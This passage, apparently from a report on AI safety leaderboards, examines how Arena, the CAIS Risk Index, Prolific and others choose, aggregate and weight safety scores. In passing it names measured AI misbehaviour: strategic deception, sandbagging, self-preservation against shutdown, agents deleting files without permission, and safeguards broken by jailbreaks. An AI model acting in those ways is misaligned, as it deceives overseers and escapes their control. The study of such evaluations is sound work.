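In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a model of that name took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranked model wasn't the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", a phrase Willison missed when reporting the result in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later added a correction about. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that the ranking applied to the public release.

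Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as long and heavily formatted, with many emoji. In a statement that Willison quoted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. When Arena added the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

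Readers were mistaken about which model had received the score. More votes would not have corrected this error, because voters did prefer the experimental model and its score was probably accurate.

Arena now lists a model shortly before its public release only if the company confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

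### Which version a safety score describes

The same confusion could arise on a safety leaderboard, because one product name can cover several configurations. Arena lists Claude Opus 5 at both "high" and "max" settings, and one entry for GPT-5.6 Sol names the harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Scores can also change under the same name. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1.

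The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The current policy no longer mentions this option. On a safety leaderboard, a system prompt telling the model to decline anything doubtful could raise its refusal score, but customers who wrote their own instructions wouldn't get the same protection.

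Filters outside the model can have a larger effect. Model C in the three-model example refused 99% of harmful requests. Suppose the model itself refused only 90%, and a filter in its maker's service blocked nine tenths of the rest. The leaderboard would still show 99%, but a customer who ran the model without the filter would get harmful answers to 10% of such requests instead of 1%. Reporting refusals by the model and by the filter separately would reveal this, and Artificial Analysis distinguishes between the two in the article introducing its Safety Index.

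Selecting the best of many results can also inflate safety scores. Model C's average of 84.0 comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.25 points. If its developer had tested ten equally safe versions on fresh prompts and submitted only the best result, that result would average about 85.9. Model C would then rank above Model A, at 85.0, without being any safer.

It therefore matters who runs the tests and who can withhold the results. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on newly released models and commits to publishing every result. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. A developer can still use similar tests to choose which version to release, but it can't withhold a bad result on Gray Swan's tests.

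### Models that nobody tested

FAR.AI's ranking of safeguards covered only four models when it launched in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A company choosing a model might avoid the two that failed and pick an unlisted one that could be easier to break than either.

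Coverage can also vary within a single site. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on its test of safeguards against chemical misuse but only 20 on its test of cheating by agents, so coming first on the second test means beating far fewer models.

Missing results become more misleading when a leaderboard averages only the available results. If Model A alone had no result for keeping to permitted actions, its average would rise from 85.0 to 92.7 because it would cover only the other three categories, while B and C would still be averaged over all four.

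A leaderboard can omit an untested model, rank it last, or leave its score blank. If the model is omitted, readers have no reason to wonder about it. Ranking it last suggests that it failed. A blank score at least shows that a result is missing, but readers have to guess why. There seems to be no experiment comparing these options on a safety leaderboard, so designers have to rely on reasoning to choose between them.

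A missing result can mean different things depending on why it is missing. Arena's December safety leaderboard was a preview, and 凤凰网科技 reported that Arena plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini with the same method. Their absence is therefore no evidence about their safety. If developers could refuse to take part, an absence would be more worrying, because those expecting bad results would have the most reason to refuse. A leaderboard could list untested models separately below the ranking and give the reason for each, such as "test planned", "no access" or "developer declined".

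### Who pays for Arena

Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay based on usage, so this income isn't guaranteed to continue.

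Investors have also put large sums into the company. A January funding round led by Felicis and UC Investments valued it at $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the October round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, raised the valuation to $3.1 billion. Neither announcement names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as an investor.

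The obvious worry is that Arena might favour its customers. In Equity's podcast interview *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), Arena's founders say its neutrality is structural, because users' votes determine the scores and anyone can inspect the code that turns the votes into a ranking. This is a good safeguard against staff secretly adding points to a customer's score, but none of the criticisms by Singh and colleagues depends on Arena having done that.

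However, the safeguard doesn't cover decisions about what to test and publish. Arena decides how many private versions it has room for, how often each model appears and when to retire it. Outsiders can check the calculation on the part of the data that Arena releases, but they can't check private results. The argument also applies less well to the Alignment Index and the December safety leaderboard, which rely on AI judges instead of votes.

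## Combining the tests into a single score

A leaderboard's results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each category. To rank the models, the leaderboard's maker needs a rule that turns each row into one aggregate score. Most makers use the plain average, a habit that *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) attributes to "unspoken utilitarian principles".

Other rules differ in how far they let a good result in one category make up for a bad one in another. Most research on these rules uses benchmarks of AI ability, with only a few examples from safety, but the arithmetic is the same.

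### Four rules and four rankings

The arithmetic mean is the sum of a model's scores divided by n, the number of categories. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of those scores. The minimum is the model's lowest score. The average rank is the mean of the model's rankings across the categories, so a lower number is better.

In the three-model example, Model A scored 96, 90, 92 and 62; Model B scored 84, 86, 85 and 83; and Model C scored 99, 75, 78 and 84.

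| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | A, B, C |
| Geometric mean | 83.8 | 84.5 | 83.5 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 62 | 83 | 75 | B, C, A |
| Average rank | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.0 | A, C, B |

An arithmetic mean lets a gain in one category fully offset an equal loss in any other. Model A trails Model B by 21 points on keeping to permitted actions, but it leads by 12, 4 and 7 points in the other categories, 23 in total, so it has the higher mean.

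The geometric mean lets high scores make up for low ones less easily. If one score halves, another has to double to make up for it, and a single zero makes the result zero. Raising A's 62 by a point raises its result about one and a half times as much as raising its 96 by a point, so the rule favours models with similar scores across the tests, like B.

The geometric mean can also rank the models differently depending on whether the group records safe or unsafe responses. If it recorded unsafe ones, A would have 4, 10, 8 and 38, and the geometric means would be 10.5 for A, 15.5 for B and 9.7 for C. Lower would now be better, so the order would be C, A, B, the reverse of the order in the table. C's 1% failure rate on harmful requests pulls its mean down sharply, whereas the difference between 99% and 96% safe responses has little effect on the geometric mean of safe responses. The arithmetic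 mean gives the same order either way.

Using the minimum score allows no compensation. That suits a user who can't tolerate any serious weakness, but it discards a lot of information. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for companies, six of the nine got an F for existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Under a minimum rule all six would tie, although their overall scores ranged from 1.32 for Meta to 0.33 for Mistral. The institute's method allows compensation. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, despite a D+ for existential safety.

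A model's lowest category score also tends to reflect bad luck, just as the best score among several versions tends to reflect good luck. If a model had a true score of 84.5 in all four categories and was tested on 200 prompts in each, its lowest score would average about 81.9. Adding more categories would lower that average further.

When ranks are averaged, a model can make up for a low rank on one test with a high rank on another, but the size of the gap between scores doesn't count. On keeping to permitted actions, A finishes 21 points behind B and B finishes one point behind C, yet each gap counts as one place.

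These differences can decide first place among real models. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed eight models' scores on HELM AIR, a Stanford safety benchmark with four categories. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90. GPT-5 led because of one category, system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 against Claude's 0.81. Claude was slightly ahead in two others, and they tied in the last. By average rank Claude would come first, with 1.375 to GPT-5's 1.625, or at worst share first place if the tie is due to rounding. A reader who thinks system and operational risks are the main danger should prefer the mean here, but couldn't learn that from the ranking alone.

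### When another model joins the list

With average rank, a model's position can also depend on which other models are listed. Suppose the group adds Model D, which scores 97, 70, 70 and 70. D is worse than C in every category, but it narrowly beats A on refusals and on keeping to permitted actions, so A drops a place in both. A's average rank goes from 1.75 to 2.25 while C's stays at 2.0, so C takes first place even though neither model's scores have changed. If C's developer had also made D, it could have moved C into first place by releasing D.

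Under the other three rules, D would not affect the order of A, B and C. But rules similar to average rank are widely used. Stanford's HELM leaderboards have used the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons a model wins against all other models across all tests. When there are no ties, it gives the same order as average rank.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this to a famous result about elections by treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions for every possible set of votes:

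- It always produces a consistent order.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter decides everything.

Average rank violates the third condition. The theorem covers methods that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses scores. But anyone who uses the mean has to assume that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another.

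The problem also occurs in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on each of the 57 subjects in the general-knowledge test MMLU by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of answer. In world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate of the 16 models, made Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 swap places near the top. Such swaps occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects. The weakness is therefore widespread, but this result doesn't show how often an ordinary new release would trigger it.

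Another option is to compare two models at a time and let the majority of measures decide, but the results can go in circles. On the subject of formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. By searching through combinations of measures, Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such circle in 51 subjects. Circles can't occur if the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure's scores have a single peak and fall away on either side. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures examined, so a leaderboard maker can check whether its own data meet it before choosing this method.

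One clear advantage of the mean win rate is that it is harder to cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tests a developer would have to train its model on to reach first place. They assumed that training on a test puts the model first on that test and doesn't change its other results. On MMLU, the median model had to be trained on 16 of the 57 subjects under the arithmetic mean, but 44.5 under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the figures were 13 and 22 respectively.

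This is likely because a huge lead on one test raises an average a lot, but adds no more to the mean win rate than a narrow lead does. Not every rule based on ranks gives this protection. When the majority of tests decides between each pair of models, winning about half the tests is enough, and on BIG-Bench Hard the median model needed only 12. A leaderboard maker worried about developers training on the tests therefore has some reason to use the mean win rate, though concern about weak models cluttering the list is a reason not to.

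### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable a particular leaderboard is, which Arrow's theorem doesn't show. Their measure of diversity is 0 if every test puts the models in the same order and 1 if the orders match no better than chance. By their formula, the three-model example scores 0.94 because its categories put the models in very different orders. The eight models' HELM AIR results score only about 0.06 because most of the order is the same across categories. The choice of rule there matters mainly for the top two models.

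Their other measure, sensitivity, is how far the final ranking can move after a change that shouldn't matter. For rank-based benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in a test's key with random ones, which pulls all the models' scores on that test towards chance but keeps the models in the same order.

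In the three-model example, suppose coin tosses decided half the marks for honesty and for resisting hidden instructions. A's 90 and 92 would become 70 and 71, B's 86 and 85 would become 68 and 67.5, and C's 75 and 78 would become 62.5 and 64. The models' order within each category stays the same, but the averages are now 74.8 for A, 75.6 for B and 77.4 for C. The overall order is now C, B, A, which none of the earlier calculations gave, and these results can produce all six possible orders.

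Zhang and Hardt found a correlation between diversity and sensitivity of 0.96 across seven benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across eleven rank-based ones. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the changes could reverse the order of 54% of its pairs of models. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are more similar to each other, had a diversity of 0.13, and the changes could reverse 12% of its pairs.

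These are close to worst cases. An algorithm searched for the most damaging changes and could randomise up to 99% of a test's answers, which is nearly the same as deleting the test. When at least half of each test had to be left intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. It is also debatable whether such changes are irrelevant, since randomising answers pulls a test's scores closer together, which has much the same effect as reducing its weight.

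It is hard to avoid trading stability for coverage, though. When the tests disagree, the combined order is a compromise, so changing the weights or adding models can put a different model first, which can't happen when every test agrees. A maker could get a perfectly stable safety ranking by running one test ten times, but the ranking would cover only what that test measures. Makers of safety leaderboards choose unlike tests to cover more of what safety means, so they should expect first place to change easily. They can find out how easily with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *BenchBench* (2024), a software package that calculates both measures.

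### The case for one number

A leaderboard's maker might therefore prefer to publish only the table, without a total score, but few people would read it. Prolific's study of 24 models and 37 behaviours produced 888 average marks, and somebody choosing a chatbot for an office will not go through them.

A single score also makes it harder for developers to advertise only the categories that favour their model. In the three-model example, the developers of A and C could each truthfully advertise the best results in two of the four categories. An aggregate score removes that choice if the leaderboard's maker fixes the scoring rule before seeing the results. A maker who chooses the rule afterwards can pick any of the six possible rankings of the three models.

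A single score can hide the failure that matters to a particular user. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) argues that safety is "a contextual and plural concept". In healthcare it may mean protecting patients' privacy and getting diagnoses right, while in education it may mean keeping material suitable for the pupils' age. A hospital and a school could need different models, in which case one ranking can't be correct for both.

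How serious this is depends on whether models that do well on one behaviour also tend to do well on the others. If honest models are nearly always robust and respectful of privacy too, a single score loses little information. *Pressure Reveals Character*, the paper behind Prolific's leaderboard, tested this. It used the AI judge's marks out of 5 on 904 scenarios to compute the first principal component of the 37 behaviours, much as Ren and colleagues had done for capability tests.

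That weighted sum, the first component, accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, and the second accounted for 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely account for more than about 14%. More than 95% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive. The researchers call the result a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor psychologists find in intelligence tests.

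The results are decent support for a rough overall ranking. The models' average marks ran from 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 2.92 for Mistral Large 3, and a gap this wide very probably means better behaviour on most of the 37 counts. The order of neighbouring models means much less. Grok 4.1 ranked eighth by its share of passes but would have ranked eleventh by its average mark.

Explaining 60% of the variation is not enough to predict a typical behaviour well. For such a behaviour, someone who knows a model's general score will still make errors about 63% as large as those of someone who doesn't (the square root of the unexplained 39.8%). The general factor accounts for about 93% of the variation in strategic deception, but only 5% in sandbagging (hiding abilities during a test), where nearly all the models did well, and about 1% in self-preservation. A buyer worried about agents resisting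 shutdown would learn almost nothing about self-preservation from the overall score.

The percentage also describes differences between models, not how safe any of them is. If every model failed the same test equally badly, the factor would be just as strong. Something like this happened with robustness, which covers resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks. It was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 in the safety category and 4.03 in robustness.

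It isn't clear what the factor is, either. It had a correlation of 0.72 with general capability among the 19 models with a capability score, so capability could account for about half of its variation. The factor could also reflect developers training many of these behaviours at once. The same AI judge marked everything, so a bias towards a model's general style would raise all of that model's marks together. This is less of a worry because the judge's scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 scenarios.

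The paper acknowledges that the pattern may not hold in a larger sample, because there are fewer models than behaviours and several models come from the same developers. It also may not hold in other languages, because all the scenarios are in English. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. That test measured ability, but the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that good behaviour in English carries over to other languages.

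### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety launched a dashboard that summarizes a model's risk in a single score, the Risk Index. The index is the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Usefulness in answering biology questions with both harmless and dangerous uses |
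| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | Giving deliberately false answers under pressure |
| Machiavelli | Deceiving and exploiting others in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Taking intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, average on the six tests, 33.6. CAIS's newsletter called it "the safest frontier model", which is a broader claim than the average supports. The newsletter also mentioned that Anthropic's audit had found the model somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks and inclined to dishonesty.

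An average of such different things is hard to interpret. It treats a point of overconfidence on exam questions as equal to a point of help with dangerous virology, which few people would accept if asked. It also lets low risk on some tests fully offset high risk on another. A model that scored 80 on the virology test and 24 on each of the others would average 33.3 and would have ranked as the safest frontier model, ahead of Opus 4.5.

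A milder case followed within weeks, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 entered the index as the third-safest frontier model despite scoring 80 on hazardous virology questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. The index used a plain average, so good results on other tests made up for the 80. CAIS could instead have given virology more weight or set a pass mark for it.

Prolific's work gives the index some support. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took the first three places on the Risk Index in December, and the same three models lead in *Pressure Reveals Character*, with the two Claude models almost level. Two groups using different tests found the same top three, as expected if a general factor exists. But GPT-5.2's virology result shows that a model can do well on both lists and still have a weakness that could matter a great deal to someone worried about biological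 weapons.

In spring 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* ranked GPT-5.5 fourth on the index, behind three Anthropic models. Its biggest weakness was again the virology test, but it did better on MASK than the models from every other leading company. Both newsletters reported the weak result next to the rank, but anyone who repeats only the rank leaves that result out.

Prolific's live *Alignment Leaderboard* has a simple remedy, a "Weak Spot" column beside the overall score. On the Risk Index, such a column would have shown "virology, 80" next to GPT-5.2's third place.

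## Weighting the categories

A leaderboard that takes a simple average of several tests gives them equal weight, whether or not its makers believe the tests matter equally. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, for example, averages six tests, so each counts for a sixth of the score.

To use other weights, the maker multiplies each category's score s by its weight w and adds the results:

aggregate score = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + wn × sn

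The weights add up to 100% and follow the order of the earlier table: refusing harmful requests, honesty under pressure, resisting hidden instructions, and keeping to permitted actions. In the three-model example, each of three sets of weights puts a different model first.

| Weights | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | A, B, C |
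| 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | 80.4 | 84.2 | 84.0 | B, C, A |
| 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 81.4 | 83.9 | 88.5 | C, B, A |

The second set might suit a company that lets agents act freely on its own servers. The third might suit someone who worries about misuse and overreach but can check a model's honesty in other ways.

Weights determine how much a gain in one category offsets a loss in another. Under the second set, one extra point for keeping to permitted actions makes up for losing two points in any other category. That is a much more specific claim than "permitted actions matter most", and few leaderboard makers explain why they believe it.

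Model A's lead is also fragile. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, A comes first only when permitted actions get less than 26.7% of the weight. B leads from there to 50%, and C leads above that. Moving from 25% to 27% would put B ahead of A, and it is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to justify one figure over the other.

Weights matter less when models rank similarly across categories. The general factor in Prolific's data suggests that reweighting its 37 behaviours would seldom move a model from top to bottom, though models with adjacent ranks could easily swap. But *Pressure Reveals Character* also notes that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict, and that how models resolve the conflict varies with the pressure they are under. When models make different trade-offs, the weights determine which trade-off the leaderboard rewards.

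### Weights that nobody chose

Makers can also set weights by accident. Suppose the group in the three-model example had written only 50 prompts for permitted actions, because agent tasks take longer to build, and 200 for each other category. If it pooled all 650 prompts and reported the share of safe responses, permitted actions would have a weight of 7.7% and the other categories 30.8% each. A would score 90.3, B 84.8 and C 84.0. A's lead over B would grow from half a point to about 5.5 points, even though the models behaved as before. Averaging within each category before combining the categories avoids this.

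The number of tests on a subject has the same effect. Princeton's *Methodology*, which explains the university's reliability scores for agents, uses four measures of consistency: one for outcomes, one for resources such as time and cost, and two for the steps an agent takes. Weighting all four equally would have made steps half of the consistency score. Princeton averages the two step measures first, so outcomes, resources and steps each count for a third.

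A category can also have zero weight. Princeton measures safety but leaves it out of its overall reliability score, which averages only consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton's reason is that safety concerns broken constraints, not how reliably an agent performs its tasks. The distinction is sensible, but an agent could come first overall while leaking personal data or deleting files. The slight improvement in overall reliability that Princeton found over 24 months therefore includes no safety results.

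Princeton's separate safety score counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and includes only the worst violation in each task. Four tasks whose worst violation is low-severity therefore lower the score as much as one task with a high-severity violation.

Even a published weight can mislead readers, because a category's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. This distinction between weight and influence comes from work on composite indicators, which combine several measures of something like a country's development or a university's quality. If all three models had scored 99 on refusing harmful requests, that category would still carry a quarter of the weight, but the order would be B, A, C, the same as if the group had dropped the category.

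When the categories are unrelated to one another, the share of the variation in the aggregate score that comes from category i is:

influence of i = (wi × di)² / sum of (wj × dj)² over all categories

Here d is the standard deviation of the models' scores in a category. Two categories with equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 2 points would have influences of 96% and 4%. To make their influence equal, the maker would need weights of one sixth and five sixths. If scores in two categories rise and fall together, the calculation also has to include their correlation, and each category's influence then seems to include some of the other's.

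A refusal test that every leading model passes keeps its stated weight but no longer affects how those models rank against each other. A reader who sees "refusals: 25%" may believe that refusals account for a quarter of the difference between two of these models, when they account for none of it.

### The mix of prompts

On a leaderboard based on user votes, a category's weight depends on how often users ask about it. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, sorting the prompts into 400 narrow topics and then into 53 categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, probably because many of Arena's users are developers. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and users picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons even though the answers often barely differed. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many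 times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

The researchers then ranked the models within each category and compared each ranking with the overall one. In home maintenance the rank correlation was above 0.93, so the two orders were nearly the same. The correlation was 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

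Some of this movement is noise, because each category contains far fewer votes than the whole dataset. But the researchers adjusted for small samples, and chance is unlikely to produce a record like MiniMax M1's. They also used win rates, which, unlike Arena's scores, don't account for the strength of a model's opponents. The exact placings are uncertain and the models are now old, but the overall list would have been a poor guide for a team choosing a data-processing model in 2025.

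A small change in the mix of prompts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes on programming and 45% of votes on everything else. If programming makes up 30% of the prompts, X wins 49.5% of votes overall and ranks below Y. If it makes up 40%, X wins 51% and ranks above Y.

Arena itself changes the mix from time to time. In July 2025, it strengthened the filter that limits how often its most common prompts count. The whole filter removes about 10% of votes. In May 2026, Arena added votes from ordinary chats with a single model, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons. The prompts in these comparisons were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Arena corrected for two biases in the new votes, a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. Those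 corrections don't restore the old mix of prompts, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

Removing repeats and adding harder questions probably improved the ranking. But a reader who sees a model drop two places would naturally assume a rival had improved, when users may have asked for different things.

### Adjusting for style and facts

Voters also give weight to how an answer looks. *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, 2024) opens with the question of why GPT-4o-mini did so well on the leaderboard and why Claude ranked so low. It then sets out a correction called style control. Normally, the predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between two models' scores. Style control adds four features of the answers to the calculation: length, headings, bold text and lists.

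For length, the added feature is:

length difference = (length of answer 1 − length of answer 2) / (length of answer 1 + length of answer 2)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) differ by 2% on this measure, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%. The fit estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and attributes that part of the success to style instead of the model. Length mattered much more than the other three features.

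With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. In 2025 Arena tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the features it controlled for. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which had reached second place on the ordinary leaderboard, then dropped. Grok 3 also dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

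Style control can correct too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go with quality, for instance when an answer is longer because it includes the reasoning. In that case the correction takes away credit the model deserved. Style also had a different effect in search, so in August 2025 Arena switched its search leaderboard back to uncorrected scores by default.

Li and colleagues also mention words associated with refusal as a feature the method could include. This matters for safety because refusing tends to lose votes. Including the feature would remove the average penalty for declining, whether the request was harmful or harmless, while leaving it out keeps whatever penalty voters impose. Either way, Arena is deciding how refusals count.

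Arena's factuality adjustment, introduced in July 2026, has an explicit weight. Software picks out claims in the two answers that someone could check on the web, and search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true and loses when they are false, so a model never loses for making no claims. Arena then looks for the scores that best fit both the votes and the factual results:

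total error = 75% × error in predicting votes + 25% × error in predicting factual results

OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally rose or held steady as the weight on facts increased, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Arena found only a weak correlation between popularity and accuracy, which is why the weight matters so much.

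It expected that with a 25% weight on factuality, an unfactual model would be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". Whether that holds depends on how popular the model is. If two models face only each other, each model's combined win rate is 75% of its share of votes plus 25% of its share of factual wins. A model that won 60% of votes and only 30% of factual comparisons would still win, with 52.5%. Factual comparisons matter far more when models are almost level on votes. With a two-point lead like the one at the top of Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026 (50.3% of votes), a model would lose first place if it won fewer than about 49% of factual comparisons.

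Arena also scaled the factual results to vary as much as the votes do. Otherwise, whichever results were more spread out would have more influence than their stated weight should give them.

The adjustment is off by default, so most visitors probably never see it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the 25% weight as a balance and warns that the checking is "very pedantic". A long answer that is 90% true may help more than a short one that is entirely true. That is fair for everyday questions, but someone asking about drug doses would want a higher weight, and readers can't change the weight themselves.

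### Alignment in Arena's agent index

An agent that deletes files without permission should arguably place lower in Arena's overall ranking of agents. Arena revised that ranking on 18 November 2026 and named it the Agent Arena Index. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Arena's announcements, the index covers "capability signals" across all kinds of task, and the Alignment Index remains "a parallel measure alongside" it. Alignment results therefore appear to have no weight in the overall index.

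The narrower Coding Index fits this reading, because none of the four signals Arena lists for it measures alignment. The signals are task completion, praise versus complaints, steerability (how well an agent follows the user's corrections) and bash reliability (how rarely its commands fail).

Arena's announcement doesn't give the weights of the signals that count. When Arena launched the agent ranking in June, it scored five signals separately and averaged them, so each had a weight of 20%. In November it retired one, which penalised agents for calling tools that don't exist, because the best models now rarely make that mistake. If the index is still a plain average, the other four signals now have a weight of 25% each. The retired signal probably had little influence on the order of the best models, since they all did well on it.

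Bad behaviour can still lower an agent's overall score indirectly. A user who notices a deleted file will probably complain or mark the task as a failure, but users often don't notice. The day before the revision, Arena announced that its Alignment Index would no longer rely on users objecting. Instead, AI judges would read every sampled session in full to catch unauthorised actions that users had missed. Measured failure rates generally rose under the new method. Failures that only a full review catches are the least likely to affect the Agent Arena Index, so first place there is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy.

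Redefining a signal can matter as much as changing its weight. Until October, the bash signal measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. Arena replaced this measure with the number of failures per command, and many models moved on the leaderboard. The steerability signal had the same flaw until September, because it counted whether an agent fixed a mistake but not whether it avoided one.

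### Who should set the weights

Experts could set the weights. A panel of security specialists, doctors and people who deploy agents would know more about the harms than most readers do, and everyone would get the same ranking. But experts who agree about facts can still disagree about values, and knowledge of viruses does not settle how many points of honesty a point of biosecurity is worth. Experts may also weight categories by importance without considering how much the models differ. If a panel gives honesty 40% because it is important, but all the models are about equally honest, honesty will hardly affect the ranking. It would be better to show the panel pairs of invented models, ask which is safer, and work out the weights from the answers.

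A leaderboard can also let readers choose the weights. Dynaboard, a platform from 2021, let users adjust the weights of measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Jung and colleagues built a similar tool for Arena's votes, in which users select categories of prompts, give some of them double weight and see how the ranking changes. Users can also open the prompts behind any result.

Ten people with experience of AI tried it in 45-minute sessions, and they mostly used it sensibly. One ignored a 100% win rate for Kimi in mathematics education because it came from too few votes. Another decided that comparing decimals mattered little for a tutoring tool because the students could do that themselves. A participant who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro beat it in the categories that mattered for the job.

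The study shows that experienced people can use such a tool thoughtfully, but not that it helps them choose better models, since it had no comparison group and no correct answer to check their choices against. The participants averaged more than five years' experience, and an ordinary reader might never adjust the controls. Jung and colleagues warn that users may set weights out of narrow aims, incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases. A manager who already prefers Model C could raise the weight on refusals until C ranks first, then present the result as an independent ranking. Developers could do the same in advertisements.

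The maker could instead calculate how often each model leads across many sets of weights. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on its assumptions. The shares below are for the three-model example and assume that every permitted set of weights is equally likely.

| Weights allowed | A leads | B leads | C leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| At least 10% for every category | 52% | 25% | 23% |
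| At least 30% for permitted actions | 0% | 54% | 46% |

A reader of the first row would learn that A wins more often than any other model but loses about half the time, which is a much weaker belief than "A is the safest". Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and the last row shows that a maker who insists on 30% for permitted actions rules A out in advance. A's 49% is the share of possible weightings under which it wins, but readers could easily mistake it for the chance that A is the safest model.

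Publishing the weight at which the order changes avoids most of these problems. Readers told that "A leads unless permitted actions count for more than 26.7%" can see which judgement decides first place and make it themselves. Arena has done something close to this for factuality by plotting every model's score at weights from 0% to 100%. A single plot can't cover every combination of four or more categories, but a leaderboard's maker could vary one weight at a time, keep the others in proportion, and list the changes in order that occur nearest to the published weights.

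## Working out which ranks the data support

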